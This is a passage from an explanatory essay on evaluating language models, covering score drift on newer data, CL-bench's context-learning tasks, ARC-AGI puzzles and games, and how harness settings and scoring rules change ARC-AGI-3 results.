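Suppose a model trained on 2015 text has a loss of 3.20 on 2020 text, while the model trained on 2020 text has a loss of 3.10. The first model's excess loss is 0.10. If the 2020 pages are hard for every model to predict, both losses are higher, but the difference between them stays about the same. The second model serves as the specially trained model in the previous section's method for separating difficulty from shift.

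In all three collections, excess loss was smallest when the training and test years were adjacent, and it grew smoothly with the gap between them. It was also larger when models were tested on text from after their training year than on text from before it. The larger loss is the one that affects users, who always need a model to work on text written after its training.

The asymmetry makes sense, since pages from 2020 can discuss 2015 but not the reverse. A crawl also picks up pages written years before, so the 2020 data probably contains some text from 2015. But part of the asymmetry may arise because later pages are better training material. Suppose training on the 2020 pages reduces a model's loss by 0.02 on text from any year. This lowers L(2020,2020), so the excess loss from 2015 to 2020 rises by 0.02. It also lowers L(2020,2015), so the excess loss in the other direction falls by 0.02.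 Better training material alone would therefore produce an asymmetry of 0.04. Thomas and colleagues found that standard measures of page quality hardly changed in two of the collections, which counts against this explanation, but the wider coverage after 2017 could have made later years more useful for training.

### Predicting the next score

If text from nearby years is more alike, scores on recent text should predict future performance better than scores on older text. Thomas and colleagues tested this with 19 open models from the Qwen3, OLMo 2, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 3 families, including six Qwen3 models with step-by-step reasoning switched on. They used 12 datasets of dated items on subjects such as medicine, patents, court cases and software vulnerabilities.

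For each model and dataset, the researchers predicted the score in the next year or month in two ways. The first prediction was the average of all earlier scores, which, like an ordinary benchmark score, treats old and new results alike. The second was the latest score alone. They ran the same comparison on published LiveCodeBench results for 28 models. The table gives the average size of the error, in points on a 100-point scale.

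| Scores | Error from averaging all past scores | Error from using the latest score | Reduction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Yearly, 12 datasets | 3.1 | 2.0 | 35.1% |
| Monthly, 10 datasets | 2.2 | 1.7 | 19.8% |
| Monthly, LiveCodeBench | 15.5 | 8.5 | 45.1% |

The percentages overstate the effect on the 12 datasets, where the improvement was about one point a year or less than half a point a month. The improvement on LiveCodeBench was seven points.

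A difference of a few points can still change which model a user should choose. Suppose the shop is choosing between two models and has tested both on old customer messages:

| Messages from | Model A | Model B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2021 | 84% | 70% |
| 2022 | 82% | 74% |
| 2023 | 78% | 77% |
| 2024 | 74% | 79% |
| Average | 79.5% | 75% |
| 2025 (not yet known) | 71% | 80% |

Model A has the higher average score, but model B has the higher score for 2024. If the shop relied on the average, it would choose model A, which is 9 points less accurate than model B in 2025.

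Past averages were also misleading on WildTime-arXiv, a dataset in which models guess a scientific paper's subject category from its title. In each of 11 years, Llama-3.1-70B had the highest average past score of the 19 models, but Qwen3-32B with reasoning performed best in 10 of those years. This was the worst such failure in the study. Across all the yearly data, methods that accounted for time roughly halved the number of choices that scored more than two points below the best model.

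With monthly data, however, choosing the model with the highest latest score worked less well than choosing the one with the highest average score, even though the latest score predicted performance more accurately. This is because much of the prediction error is the same for all models. If next month's items are unusually hard, every prediction will be too high, but the ranking may not change. After Thomas and colleagues removed this shared error, the latest score's advantage in monthly prediction fell from 19.8% to 3.3%.

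A single month's score can also be noisy. At 80% accuracy, the standard error is 4 points for 100 items and 1.2 points for a year's 1,200 items. The latest score is therefore better only when performance changes by more than the noise. Chronos-2, a general-purpose forecasting model, used the whole series of past scores and reduced the monthly error to 1.3 points. Its forecasts were also a better basis for choosing models than the average was. For yearly scores, it was only slightly more accurate than the latest score, and on LiveCodeBench it was slightly less accurate.

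These forecasts are simulations, since Llama 3.1, for example, did not exist in 2015. A model released in 2024 may have trained on text from both the year used for the prediction and the year being predicted. A real user has to predict performance on data from after the training cutoff, where any benefit from contamination ends. LiveCodeBench allows a closer approximation of that task. When the researchers took both the past scores and the month to be predicted from after each model's cutoff, using the latest score still reduced the error by 39.0%.

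### Why scores rise or fall

Models sometimes score higher on newer items. Thomas and colleagues tested two versions of GPT-5.6, Sol and Luna, on two datasets. On SCIDOCA, where the model identifies which papers a scientific paragraph cites, both versions did worse on more recent papers. On StreamingQA, which contains questions about news articles from 2007 to 2020, both did better on more recent articles. On both datasets, the latest year's score was the best single predictor of the next year's score.

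The StreamingQA articles all appeared years before GPT-5.6, so a training cutoff can't explain its improvement. The web may contain more text about news from 2020 than about news from 2007. For SCIDOCA, one possible cause is that newer questions are harder. The model chooses among all the papers that the source paper cites, so newer questions have more wrong options if reference lists have grown. Comparing papers with equally long reference lists would test this.

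Other benchmarks show little change on newer data. *SWE-bench Goes Live!* (2025) tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet on software problems reported between early 2024 and early 2025, and found no clear link between a problem's age and the model's success in fixing it.

Labels can also change. The subject categories behind WildTime-arXiv have changed over the years, but the dataset keeps an older version of them, so a model could be marked wrong for giving a category's current name. In the patent dataset, Thomas and colleagues used the current classification for patents from every year, which should reduce this problem. One of the medical datasets avoids it entirely, because summaries are scored only on whether they have three bullet points and at most 50 words.

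The test on 12 datasets can't separate the effects of changes in topic, difficulty, labels and contamination, any of which can make a score drift. A user who only wants to choose a model for next year may not need to know the cause, but a researcher who wants to show that a model fails to generalise to new material has to add a comparison that holds the other causes fixed.

*AlgoBench* (2026) used such a comparison to look for contamination. GPT-4o solved 82.4% of original programming problems from 2020 and 63.8% of those from 2024. On versions altered to require a different solution, it solved about 44% and 41%. If the newer problems were much harder, scores on the altered versions would probably have fallen more between 2020 and 2024. Memorisation of older problems therefore fits the results better than a difference in difficulty, unless the alterations made the old and new problems about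 equally hard.

*LibEvoBench* (Cipollone, Titov and colleagues, 2026) isolated the effect of changes in content by testing models on functions from 29 versions of three Python libraries. Scores on functions that stayed the same in every version were nearly flat from the oldest version to the newest, but scores fell on functions that had been added, removed or modified. How close a version was to a model's cutoff did not explain the decline. A general difficulty with newer versions can't explain it either, because that would have lowered scores on the unchanged functions too.

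Telling the models which version to use made no measurable difference. Adding a description of the required function, without its name, raised accuracy by 10 to 20 points. Part of that gain probably came from clarifying which function the programmer wanted, but the gain also shows that the models could use information in the prompt to find functions they had otherwise missed.

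## Benchmarks that supply unfamiliar knowledge or rules at test time

Newly published material is new only to models trained before it appeared. Researchers can also put unfamiliar material in the prompt, as in the comparisons with fine-tuning, and test whether the model can learn from it. Dou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), at Tencent and Fudan University, use the term "context learning" for the ability to acquire new facts, rules or procedures from supplied documents and apply them. This is broader than learning from examples, because a document may state a rule without worked examples.

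### CL-bench

Dou and colleagues' benchmark, CL-bench, appeared in February 2026. It has 500 "contexts", each made up of one or more documents, and 1,899 tasks that depend on them. Inputs average about 10,000 tokens. Experts spent about 20 hours on each context and its tasks. They invented some of the material, such as the legal system of a fictional country, and altered some real material, for example by changing a scientific definition. The rest is real but obscure or very recent, such as the manual for a new product. Like flipped labels, altered material can contradict what the model learned in pretraining.

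One task concerns an invented drone delivery firm, SkyNet Logistics. The context includes documentation for the firm's control software, which has functions for navigation, payloads and safety. The model has to turn an operator's requests into pseudocode using only those functions. It must refuse unsafe requests and offer an alternative that follows the rules. The operator wants drone D-998 to take hazardous material to Sector 4 urgently, in gusting wind, and tells the model to skip the safety checks by calling `force_launch_override()`.

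No such function exists. A good answer points this out and gives a workflow that calls `Safety_request_airspace()`, which the documentation requires, with the drone and destination filled in. Google's Gemini 3 Pro refused the override, but left out the airspace request and never entered the drone's number or the sector. It met two of the four requirements on the task's checklist and failed, because a model gets credit only if it meets every requirement. The average checklist has 16.6 requirements.

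To check that the tasks required the context, Dou and colleagues ran a model without it, and the model solved fewer than 1% of the tasks. This is strong evidence that success depends on the context, but weaker evidence that the knowledge in it was new to the model. One checklist item asks for the production budget of a Star Wars film as given in "Source 1". A model may well have learned the budget in training, but it can't identify the figure in Source 1 without the context. It could also have learned most of the facts in a task and still fail because of one missing detail. The share of checklist items that a model meets without the context would better measure what it had already learned. The contexts are now public, so researchers should repeat the check on every newer model.

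### The launch results

Dou and colleagues tested ten models, all with step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 did best, solving 23.7% of the tasks, followed by Claude Opus 4.5 with 21.1%. The average was 17.2%. Setting GPT-5.1 to reason more raised its score only from 21.2% to 23.7%.

| Category | What a context might contain | Average input (tokens) | Average score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Specialist knowledge | A fictional country's laws and precedents | 8,300 | 18% |
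| Rule systems | A new game or programming language | 12,200 | 17% |
| Procedures | A product manual | 8,500 | 19% |
| Discovery and simulation | Measurements of electrons in a magnetic field | 16,700 | 12% |

Models averaged 11.8% on the last category, which requires them to infer laws from data or work inside a simulated environment. Dou and colleagues conclude that inferring a rule is harder for models than applying a stated one. The more detailed results don't fit this conclusion very well, because GPT-5.1 scored 31.1% and Claude Opus 4.5 scored 26.9% on experimental data, both above their overall scores. The low average comes from observational data and simulations, and this category also has the longest inputs.

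Even the good results on experimental data may not show that models discovered anything. Electrons in a magnetic field follow laws found in physics textbooks, so a model might only have to recognise the law and fit it to the numbers. Testing models without the context can't detect this, because no model can solve the task without the numbers.

GPT-5.1 also graded all the answers, including its own. Its judgments matched those of two other models more than 90% of the time, and people who checked 100 of its gradings found similar accuracy. But small errors matter when one failed item fails the whole task. If a grader wrongly rejected one correct item in 100, a flawless answer to a task with 17 items would fail about 16% of the time.

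### What the models miss

In *Agentic Context Learning with Self-Discovered Specification* (July 2026), Zhong, Li and colleagues examined why models fail. With medium reasoning, GPT-5.1 solved 22.55% of the tasks but met 76.0% of the individual requirements, which means that many of its failed attempts still met most of the requirements.

The requirements fall into two groups, facts and "specifications", which are the context's own rules for how to answer. Suppose a user asks a model to log anomalies in a stream of events, and a rule in a 40,000-token manual requires the log to contain the exact flag `Sequence_Gap_Warning` if a reserved event number is missing. A model that correctly reports the gap but omits the flag fails the task.

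Specifications made up 55.4% of the requirements and facts 22.6%, with the rest unclear. In each of 281 tasks, GPT-5.1 missed exactly one requirement, and 75.3% of these missed requirements were specifications. Zhong and colleagues conclude that finding and following specifications is a key bottleneck. However, their breakdown implies that GPT-5.1 met about 77% of specifications, slightly more than the 76% for all requirements, so specifications weren't harder than other requirements on average. They cause many near misses partly because they are so common.

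Zhong and colleagues tried 12 existing methods for finding relevant passages, reorganising the context or checking the answer, and none beat the plain prompt by more than a point. The scores are all multiples of 1/300, which suggests these methods ran on about 300 tasks. The standard error of each score would then be about 2.4 points, so the comparison could easily have missed a modest gain.

In the paper's own method, the model lists the context's specifications, drafts an answer, checks the draft against the list and repairs it. This raised GPT-5.1's score to 28.14%, Gemini 3 Pro's from 16.14% to 22.31%, and that of Qwen3.5-27B, an open model from Alibaba, from 14.14% to 19.42%. Using lists from other tasks lowered the score below that of the plain prompt, and a general critique with the same amount of computation gave no gain. The benefit therefore came from the list's content rather than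 the extra computation.

The lists covered 94.4% of the specifications on the hidden checklists. A typical task has about nine specifications, so if omissions are independent, a list would include all nine about 60% of the time. GPT-5.1 still failed 72% of the tasks, so it often failed to satisfy requirements it could find. CL-bench therefore measures thoroughness as well as learning, and a low score doesn't show that a model failed to understand the documents.

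All these scores come from models several generations old. OpenAI alone has since released GPT-5.6, GPT-6 and GPT-6.2, so the 28% score is weak evidence of what the latest models can do.

### Contexts with images

Much of what people need to learn at work is in charts, maps and scanned pages. *CLBench-V* (Wei, Li and colleagues, 2026) contains 3,443 tasks with images, divided into three levels. At the lowest level, a model must find and combine evidence, for example to plan a route on an underground map. At the middle level, it must apply familiar methods to new information. At the highest level, it must learn something new from the context, such as a rule or a scientific conclusion.

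One middle-level task is to calculate a company's return on equity from its financial report:

return on equity = (profit / revenue) × (revenue / assets) × (assets / equity)

A company with a profit of £12 million, revenue of £100 million, assets of £80 million and equity of £40 million has a return on equity of 0.12 × 1.25 × 2, or 30%. The formula is in accounting textbooks, so the hard part is finding the four numbers in a long report.

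The best of six models scored 0.2847 overall, on a scale from 0 to 1. The open model InternVL3.5-30B-A3B did best at the levels that test finding evidence and learning new knowledge, while Qwen3.5-Plus did best at applying new information. Qwen3.5-Plus may have been at a disadvantage because it had helped filter out tasks that looked too easy.

The overall score is a poor measure of context learning because about half the tasks come from two datasets, one on sports scenes and the other on scientific figures, and most of those tasks test whether a model can read images. Even at the highest level, a model could fail because it misread a table. Wei and colleagues kept both text and image versions of some documents, and comparing a model's scores on the two would help show whether it misread the document or failed to learn from it.

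### Intelligence as efficient learning

Neither benchmark takes account of how much training prepared a model for this kind of task. François Chollet, who created the Keras machine-learning library, argued in 2019 that a measure of intelligence has to do so. Skill at a fixed task proves little on its own, because developers can produce it with enough practice or enough hand-written rules. Chollet therefore defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. In simplified form, a system's credit for a task is proportional to

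skill reached × difficulty of generalising / (prior knowledge + experience)

averaged over many tasks. If two people become equally good at a card game, one after ten rounds and the other after ten thousand, the first gets much more credit.

Nobody can calculate Chollet's measure of intelligence for a large language model, because the model's prior knowledge and experience are mostly unknown. His benchmark, ARC-AGI, approximates it by giving each task its own rule and only a few examples. The puzzles use ideas that almost everyone has, such as objects, counting and symmetry. ARC Prize, the non-profit that Chollet founded with the entrepreneur Mike Knoop, runs the benchmark and an annual competition.

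Here is a small puzzle in the style of the first two versions. Each digit stands for a colour, and 0 is an empty cell.

```
Example 1       Example 2       Test
1 1 0 0         0 0 2 2         6 0 0 0
1 0 0 3         0 0 2 2         0 0 5 0
0 0 0 0         4 0 0 0         0 5 5 5

3 3 0 0         0 0 4 4
3 0 0 0         0 0 4 4         ?
0 0 0 0         0 0 0 0
```

In both examples the large shape takes the colour of the single cell, and the single cell disappears. The answer to the test is therefore the same arrow-like shape in colour 6, with an empty top-left corner. A solver gets two attempts, and every cell has to be right.

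ARC-AGI-1 dates from 2019. *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (2026) reports that progress was slow for several years, when the best entries searched through combinations of hand-written grid operations. ARC-AGI-2, from 2025, has harder puzzles in the same format. It has 120 public puzzles for evaluation, 120 "semi-private" ones for the leaderboards and a private set used to decide the competition. A study described in *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the competition's technical report, found that people could solve all the puzzles without training, although this doesn't mean that any one person could solve them all.

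### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaces puzzles with games. At each step the agent (the model and the software that lets it act) receives a set of legal actions and a 64-by-64 grid whose cells can each be one of 16 colours. It isn't told what the objects, rules or goal are, as Zeng, Wang and colleagues explain in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*.

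A game in this style might show a maze with a blue square, a patterned tile and a door with a different pattern. The agent tries an action and the blue square moves right. A few moves later the square crosses a white cell, and the pattern on the tile turns by 90 degrees. The agent moves the square to the door, but nothing happens. It then has to guess that the patterns must match, cross the white cell again until they do, and return to the door. The next level adds something new, such as a second white cell that changes the tile's colour.

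ARC-AGI-3's score compares the number of actions an agent takes on each level with the number taken by people playing the game for the first time. An agent gets 100% if it completes every level of every game in no more actions than this human baseline. If it takes 200 actions to finish a level where the baseline is 50, it gets only partial credit. This penalises trying everything at random, and makes ARC-AGI-3 closer to Chollet's definition than ARC-AGI-2, where a solver can test as many ideas as its computing budget allows.

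The comparison still leaves out most of what the formula includes, because the score counts only actions in the game being tested. It does not account for the human players' years of experience with video games, or for the thousands of similar games the agent may have trained on.

### The 2026 competition

Competitors have to publish their solutions, and their programs run without internet access, so they can't use commercial models such as GPT-6.2. *ARCANA* (2026) gives the computing limit for ARC-AGI-2 as 12 hours on four modest graphics processors.

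ARC Prize announced the results on December 4, 2026. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports that Yi-Chia Chen won the ARC-AGI-2 track with 91.25% on the private puzzles. Three other teams also passed the 85% needed for the Grand Prize. The 2025 winner, team NVARC, had scored 24.03% (ARC Prize, 2025). Tufa Labs won the ARC-AGI-3 track with 72.56%, and that track's Grand Prize remains unclaimed.

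Better underlying models probably explain part of the rise from 24% to 91%. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an entry that used Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, an open model with 176 billion parameters, compressed to fit the hardware. A smaller model from the same series, Qwen3.8-27B, scored 42.4% on ARC-AGI-2 in ARC Prize's *Results*. GPT-6.2, which isn't subject to the competition's limits, scored 95.8%. ARC-AGI-2 therefore no longer separates the best models well, and ARC Prize has retired it from the competition.

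### Updating the weights or keeping notes

One way for a solver to store what it learns from a puzzle is test-time training, which changes the model's weights during the test using the puzzles' examples. In the small puzzle above, the solver would train on the two examples, and perhaps on rotated and recoloured copies, until it predicted both outputs. It would then apply the new weights to the test grid, whose answer stays hidden throughout.

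CompressARC, which won a 2025 ARC Prize paper award, trains a network from random weights on only a single puzzle. It solves about 20% to 34% of ARC-AGI-1 and 4% of ARC-AGI-2. Vakde's *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents* trained a small transformer on the public training puzzles and the examples from all the evaluation puzzles together. The transformer scored 44% on ARC-AGI-1 and 7% on ARC-AGI-2. It could use the examples from one evaluation puzzle to help solve another, so its score partly measures learning across evaluation puzzles. *ARCANA*, which combines test-time training with repeated revision of candidate programs, scored 32.5% on ARC-AGI-2 and lost 7.5 points without test-time training.

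Frieder's system doesn't change its weights on the test games. For ARC-AGI-2, several agents independently write programs that turn the input grids into the output grids, and another agent inspects and revises their answers. For ARC-AGI-3, each agent tests its guesses about the rules with short series of actions. It saves confirmed rules, rejected guesses and reusable scripts in files, which it can still read after its earlier context is gone. The highest scores were 87.22 on ARC-AGI-2 and 75.56 on ARC-AGI-3. These come from the public leaderboards, so they aren't directly comparable with the winners' private scores.

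| Solver | What it learns from during the test | Where it stores what it learns | ARC-AGI-2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CompressARC | One puzzle's examples | Weights | About 4% |
| Vakde | Training puzzles and all the evaluation puzzles' examples | Weights | 7% |
| *ARCANA* | Examples and the results of its own attempts | Weights and programs | 32.5% |
| Frieder | Examples and the results of its own attempts | Programs, context and files | 87.22% |

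The systems in the table differ greatly in size and were not all scored on the same puzzles, so the results don't show that notes work better than new weights. *ARCANA* has 48 million parameters, and Frieder's model had more than a thousand times as many before compression.

Programs and notes have a practical advantage. An agent can run a program on a puzzle's examples and discard it if any output is wrong. In a game, it can compare the program's predictions with what has already happened. Zeng and colleagues' agent decides what the objects are, writes their behaviour as a program, corrects the program whenever a prediction is wrong and uses it to plan. In ARC-AGI-2, test-time training can use the correct outputs in the examples as targets. A game never shows the right action, but a solver could still train its weights to predict the next screen.

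Keeping good notes matters because a long game can exceed a model's context. Fox and colleagues won first place in the 2026 paper track with a method that saves everything the agent sees and does, and lets the agent search this record with code.

### Whether the scores predict practical performance

Recolouring grids, as ARC tasks require, has little practical use, and a low ARC score can be a poor guide to what a model can do. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) notes that GPT-5.6 Sol did badly on the benchmark's games even though it had solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a long-standing open problem in mathematics. Its verified score in July 2026 was 7.78%.

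A high score can also mislead. The Tiny Recursive Model, with about 7 million parameters, solves about 45% of ARC-AGI-1, but it isn't a language model and couldn't read a customer's message. Success on one version of ARC also doesn't guarantee success on the next. In ARC Prize's results, Inkling 2 Small and Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored 81.7% and 83.9% on ARC-AGI-2, but 2.55% and 72.44% on ARC-AGI-3. Some of that gap may come from the harness, since GPT-6.2 Astra scored anywhere from 70.3% to 100% with different harnesses.

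Supporters could reply that ARC is meant to detect new abilities, not to predict how well a model does a job. The Decoder writes that ARC-AGI-1 was probably the first benchmark to detect the breakthrough of reasoning models such as OpenAI's o3, when other benchmarks were saturated. According to Faisal, the organisers also argue that recent mathematical proofs by AI used the same abilities that ARC-AGI-3 tests: finding a goal, planning, remembering and exploring. That may be true, but GPT-5.6 Sol shows that a model can do well at one and badly at the other.

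The objection is therefore right about individual scores, especially those of specialised solvers. A shop that wants to know whether a model can follow its new refund policy would learn more from a small version of CL-bench. It could write 50 questions about the policy and ask them with and without the policy text in the prompt.

### Adaptation or practice

The private ARC puzzles protect well against memorised answers. A solver also needs the examples, because the test grid alone doesn't show what to do with it. Solving most of these puzzles therefore requires inferring something from the examples, which counts as adaptation.

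A solver that has seen thousands of recolouring puzzles may only need to recognise which familiar rule applies. Vakde says that the training puzzles contain every concept needed for the evaluation puzzles. If so, a model that knows the training set mostly needs to recombine familiar ideas. *ARC Prize 2025* warns of new forms of contamination, in which a model overfits to a benchmark without having seen its hidden items.

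CompressARC scores 4% on ARC-AGI-2 using only each puzzle's own examples and no other data. Later systems score much higher, which must be at least partly due to outside training, better methods or both. Outside knowledge can also come from a solver's designers. In *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, Case and Danger present a solver with no neural network that scored 13.33% on the public puzzles of ARC-AGI-2. It had no practice puzzles to memorise, but they had built in detectors for useful patterns, which Chollet's formula would count as prior knowledge.

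ARC Prize does measure some kinds of efficiency. Its *Leaderboard* plots scores against cost per task and limits competition entries to $50 of computing for 120 puzzles, or about 42 cents each. Neither this limit nor ARC-AGI-3's count of actions includes training before the test. Chen's 91.25% therefore shows that the system is very good at inferring the rules of new puzzles from a few examples, but not how much experience it needed to acquire that skill.

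Experiments could separate what a model learns during a test from the abilities it already had. With a small model, researchers could remove every puzzle that involves symmetry from the training data and then test the model on symmetry puzzles. For an agent playing ARC-AGI-3, they could delete its notes and context after each level and count how many more actions it needs on the next one than when it keeps them. If it needs hardly any more, it probably learned little from the earlier levels and succeeded mostly through abilities it had before the game began.

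## How the test setup and the choice of measure change the score

GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, has official scores of 62.7% and 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, the benchmark of games without instructions. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, by ARC Prize, explains that the difference comes from the harness, the software that controls what a model sees, remembers and can do during a test. With one harness, Astra could carry forward only the notes it wrote. The other also preserved its reasoning and condensed long histories.

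### What each harness keeps

A language model remembers nothing between requests, so the harness has to send it everything it needs to know about the game so far. A turn with ARC Prize's Standard harness goes roughly like this:

1. The harness sends the current grid, the legal actions and a record of the game.
2. The model reasons in private, then replies with an action and any notes.
3. The harness carries out the action, adds the reply to the record and discards the private reasoning.

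The Provider Adapter harness also keeps the private reasoning, in a form that ARC Prize can't read, and makes it available on the next turn. When the conversation gets too long, the harness uses compaction, which replaces the history with a shorter version.

Suppose a model crosses a white cell and sees a tile turn. It may reason that the tile probably has to match a door and that another crossing would test this. If its reply contains only "move left", the Standard harness doesn't carry that reasoning forward, and the model has to work it out again on the next turn.

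ARC Prize tested Astra at six levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model reasons before it replies (costs are to the nearest $100):

| Reasoning effort | Standard score | Adapter score | Standard cost | Adapter cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,100 | $17,300 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,300 | $18,100 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,700 | $18,800 |
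| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,100 | $19,300 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,200 | $21,300 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,800 | $23,500 |

Each headline score is the best result for its harness, so the two come from different rows. The gap between the harnesses is 35.9 points at maximum effort and 80.5 at low effort. Reasoning effort barely changes the score with the adapter but changes it a lot without it.

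Oddly, Astra did better under the Standard harness with private reasoning switched off than with low reasoning effort. Without private reasoning, Astra has to put any working in its visible reply, which that harness keeps. This may explain the result, but ARC Prize uses a single run for each score, so chance could also have contributed.

The adapter was cheaper in every row. On the 167 combinations of game and effort level that Astra solved with both harnesses, the adapter runs used 49% fewer tokens and were about 3.7 times faster.

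### The earlier dispute over GPT-5.6 Sol

OpenAI had already complained about the Standard harness in July 2026, after GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8%. OpenAI examined Sol's games and found that the harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action and deleted the oldest messages once the record passed 175,000 characters. Sol therefore lost its plans and its early observations.

OpenAI built a version that retained the reasoning and used compaction. Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, with about a sixth of the output tokens. OpenAI reports only one score for both changes together, so the effect of each is unknown. OpenAI also had an interest in the result, but ARC Prize later found an even larger effect in its own tests of Astra.

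Memory doesn't explain all of Astra's success. Even without access to its earlier reasoning, Astra scored 62.7% under the Standard harness, compared with Sol's 7.8%. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* argues that this is the right comparison between the two models. OpenAI's launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*, reported a score of 99.9%. Many news reports, including TNW's own, compared that score with Sol's 7.8%, but that comparison changes both the model and the harness.

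Another popular comparison, between Sol and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, also mixes test setups. Opus 5 scored 30.2% in July on the semi-private games with the Standard harness, and The Decoder reported that ARC Prize credited its lead over Sol to better reasoning. Days later, The Decoder reported OpenAI's claim that Sol was ahead again with 38.3%, but that score came from the public games with OpenAI's harness. Even before the harness change, Sol had scored 5.5 points higher on the public games than on the semi-private ones.

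ARC Prize's explanation for Opus 5's lead is also uncertain. The lead could come from better reasoning or from a habit of writing more useful notes. Strands Agents reports a score of 99.95% for Opus 5 with its own open-source harness, presumably on the public games.

### Whether a common harness is fair

ARC Prize argues that the Standard harness gives every model the same minimal interface, so nobody can attribute one model's lead to better software. ARC Prize also thinks that a future artificial general intelligence should be able to solve the games under these conditions.

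Software built for particular games can supply much of the solution. The Decoder reports that Claude Opus 4.6, using a hand-made harness, scored 97.1% on a game the harness's designers knew and 0% on an unfamiliar one. The first score is weak evidence of how well the model adapts, because people had already done some of that work.

The settings OpenAI used, by contrast, are general features that any customer can switch on, so François Chollet, ARC-AGI's creator, accepted them. He acknowledged that using different settings may not put providers on equal terms, but considered this acceptable if providers clearly report the settings and the cost.

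There is also a good argument that the Standard harness handicaps some models more than others. OpenAI trains its models to work with their earlier reasoning available, so they lose something they rely on when the harness discards it. A model that puts its plans in its visible replies loses much less.

The comparison with people also supports using the adapter. ARC Prize's testing policy aims to give every test-taker, human or AI, the same procedure. The human players could remember what they had been thinking from one move to the next, but they had no code interpreter, so a third harness that let Astra write its own maze solvers and planners was further from the human conditions.

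A low Standard score can mean that a model failed to work out the rules, or that it worked them out but didn't write them down. Astra's 99.9% shows that it could work them out, so its lower Standard score mostly reflects lost memory. The lower score is still useful, because an agent that hands a long job to a colleague, or to a fresh copy of itself, needs to write good notes.

ARC Prize now reports both conditions. In December 2026, Faisal reported the Standard scores of three newer models, which can be compared with the higher scores that he and ARC Prize give:

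| Model | Standard harness | Higher reported score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

The higher scores for GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini come from provider adapters, and Claude's presumably does too. GPT-6.2 Astra scores highest with an adapter, while Claude Fable 5.2 scores highest without one. The adapter scores are so close to the maximum that they barely separate the models. From GPT-6 Astra to GPT-6.2 Astra, the adapter score rose by only 0.1 points, but the Standard score rose by 7.6.

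### How ARC-AGI-3 turns actions into a percentage

The scoring rule matters as well as the harness. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology* gives the score for a completed level as

level score = (human baseline actions / agent's actions)²

with a maximum of 1.15. An agent that takes 20 actions where the baseline is 10 gets 0.25. Each game's score is a weighted average, in which level 1 has weight 1, level 2 has weight 2 and so on. An agent that completes only the first four of five levels can't score more than (1 + 2 + 3 + 4)/15, or 66.7%, for that game.

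Squaring the ratio can change which agent scores higher. Suppose one agent finishes all five levels but takes twice the baseline number of actions on each. It scores 25%. Another agent matches the baseline on the first three levels and never finishes the fourth, so it scores (1 + 2 + 3)/15, or 40%. Without the square, the agent that finished the game would score higher, 50% to 40%.

The commenter momom2 objects that the metric is nearly binary because it punishes play below the human level and hides play above it. The metric clearly does hide play above the human level. With the adapter and maximum effort, Astra used 51.7% fewer actions per level than the human baseline on average. An agent that needs half as many actions as the baseline would get 4 on a level if the score had no cap, but it gets only 1.15. Still, the metric isn't binary in practice, since Astra's scores under the Standard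 harness ranged from 17.5% to 62.7%.

ARC Prize had revised the rule in April 2026, well before it tested Astra. According to its *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*, the original baseline was the number of actions taken by the second-best human player, and one unlucky early choice could make that number unreachable. The new baseline is the median player's number of actions. ARC Prize also raised the maximum level score from 1 to 1.15, so that a very good level can make up for a poor one. Together the changes added about half a point to the scores of both people and AI systems. ARC Prize released new versions of 15 of the 25 public games at the same time, which is another reason to compare older and newer scores with care.

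Under the revised rule, an agent can score 100% without matching or beating the baseline on every level, although ARC Prize says that 100% means it has done so. For example, an agent that scores 1.15 on each of the first four levels of a five-level game can take 11 actions on the last, where the baseline is 10, and still get the maximum score for the game.

The baseline for each level includes only the players who completed it, so it doesn't represent the average person who tried the game, either. When an even number of players complete a level, the baseline uses the slower of the two middle players. Only two of the 14 people who tried one public game finished it, so the "median" on its last level is the slower of those two. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48% on the public games. This is compatible with ARC Prize's statement that people can solve every game, because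 that statement requires only that at least two people finished each one.

### The wording of the prompt

When ARC Prize tested Claude Opus 4.8, it reworded the harness's default prompt to invite the model to write down context to carry forward. This could matter a great deal under the Standard harness, because a model may not write notes if it hasn't been told they will be kept.

The new prompt also explains that the harness carries out the last action mentioned in a reply. If a model answered "ACTION3, because ACTION1 would hit the wall", the harness would carry out ACTION1, and a reader of the results might mistake this for a planning error. ARC Prize's software also accepts actions in JSON, a structured data format, which makes such mistakes less likely.

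The same change of prompt can help one model and harm another. When Lin and colleagues tested models on images, asking for step-by-step reasoning helped Gemini but hurt GPT-4o. Format also affects newer models unevenly. In *Robust Reasoning Benchmark*, Claude 4.6 Opus refused many of the altered prompts, while GPT-5.4 lost little accuracy on them.

Adding test items doesn't remove the error that comes from prompt wording. Suppose rewording the prompt shifts each model's score independently, with a standard deviation of 3 points. The difference between two models' scores then has a standard deviation of √(3² + 3²), or 4.2 points, so a 2-point lead with one prompt would be very weak evidence that one model is better. Averaging over nine wordings would reduce the standard deviation to 1.4 points.

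### Errors by the grader

ARC needs no judgment from a grader, because a program can check whether a grid is right or a level is complete. Open-ended tasks such as those in CL-bench need a person or another model to decide whether an answer meets the requirements. Let p be the true share of correct answers, s the share of correct answers that the grader accepts and f the share of wrong answers that it accepts. The measured score is

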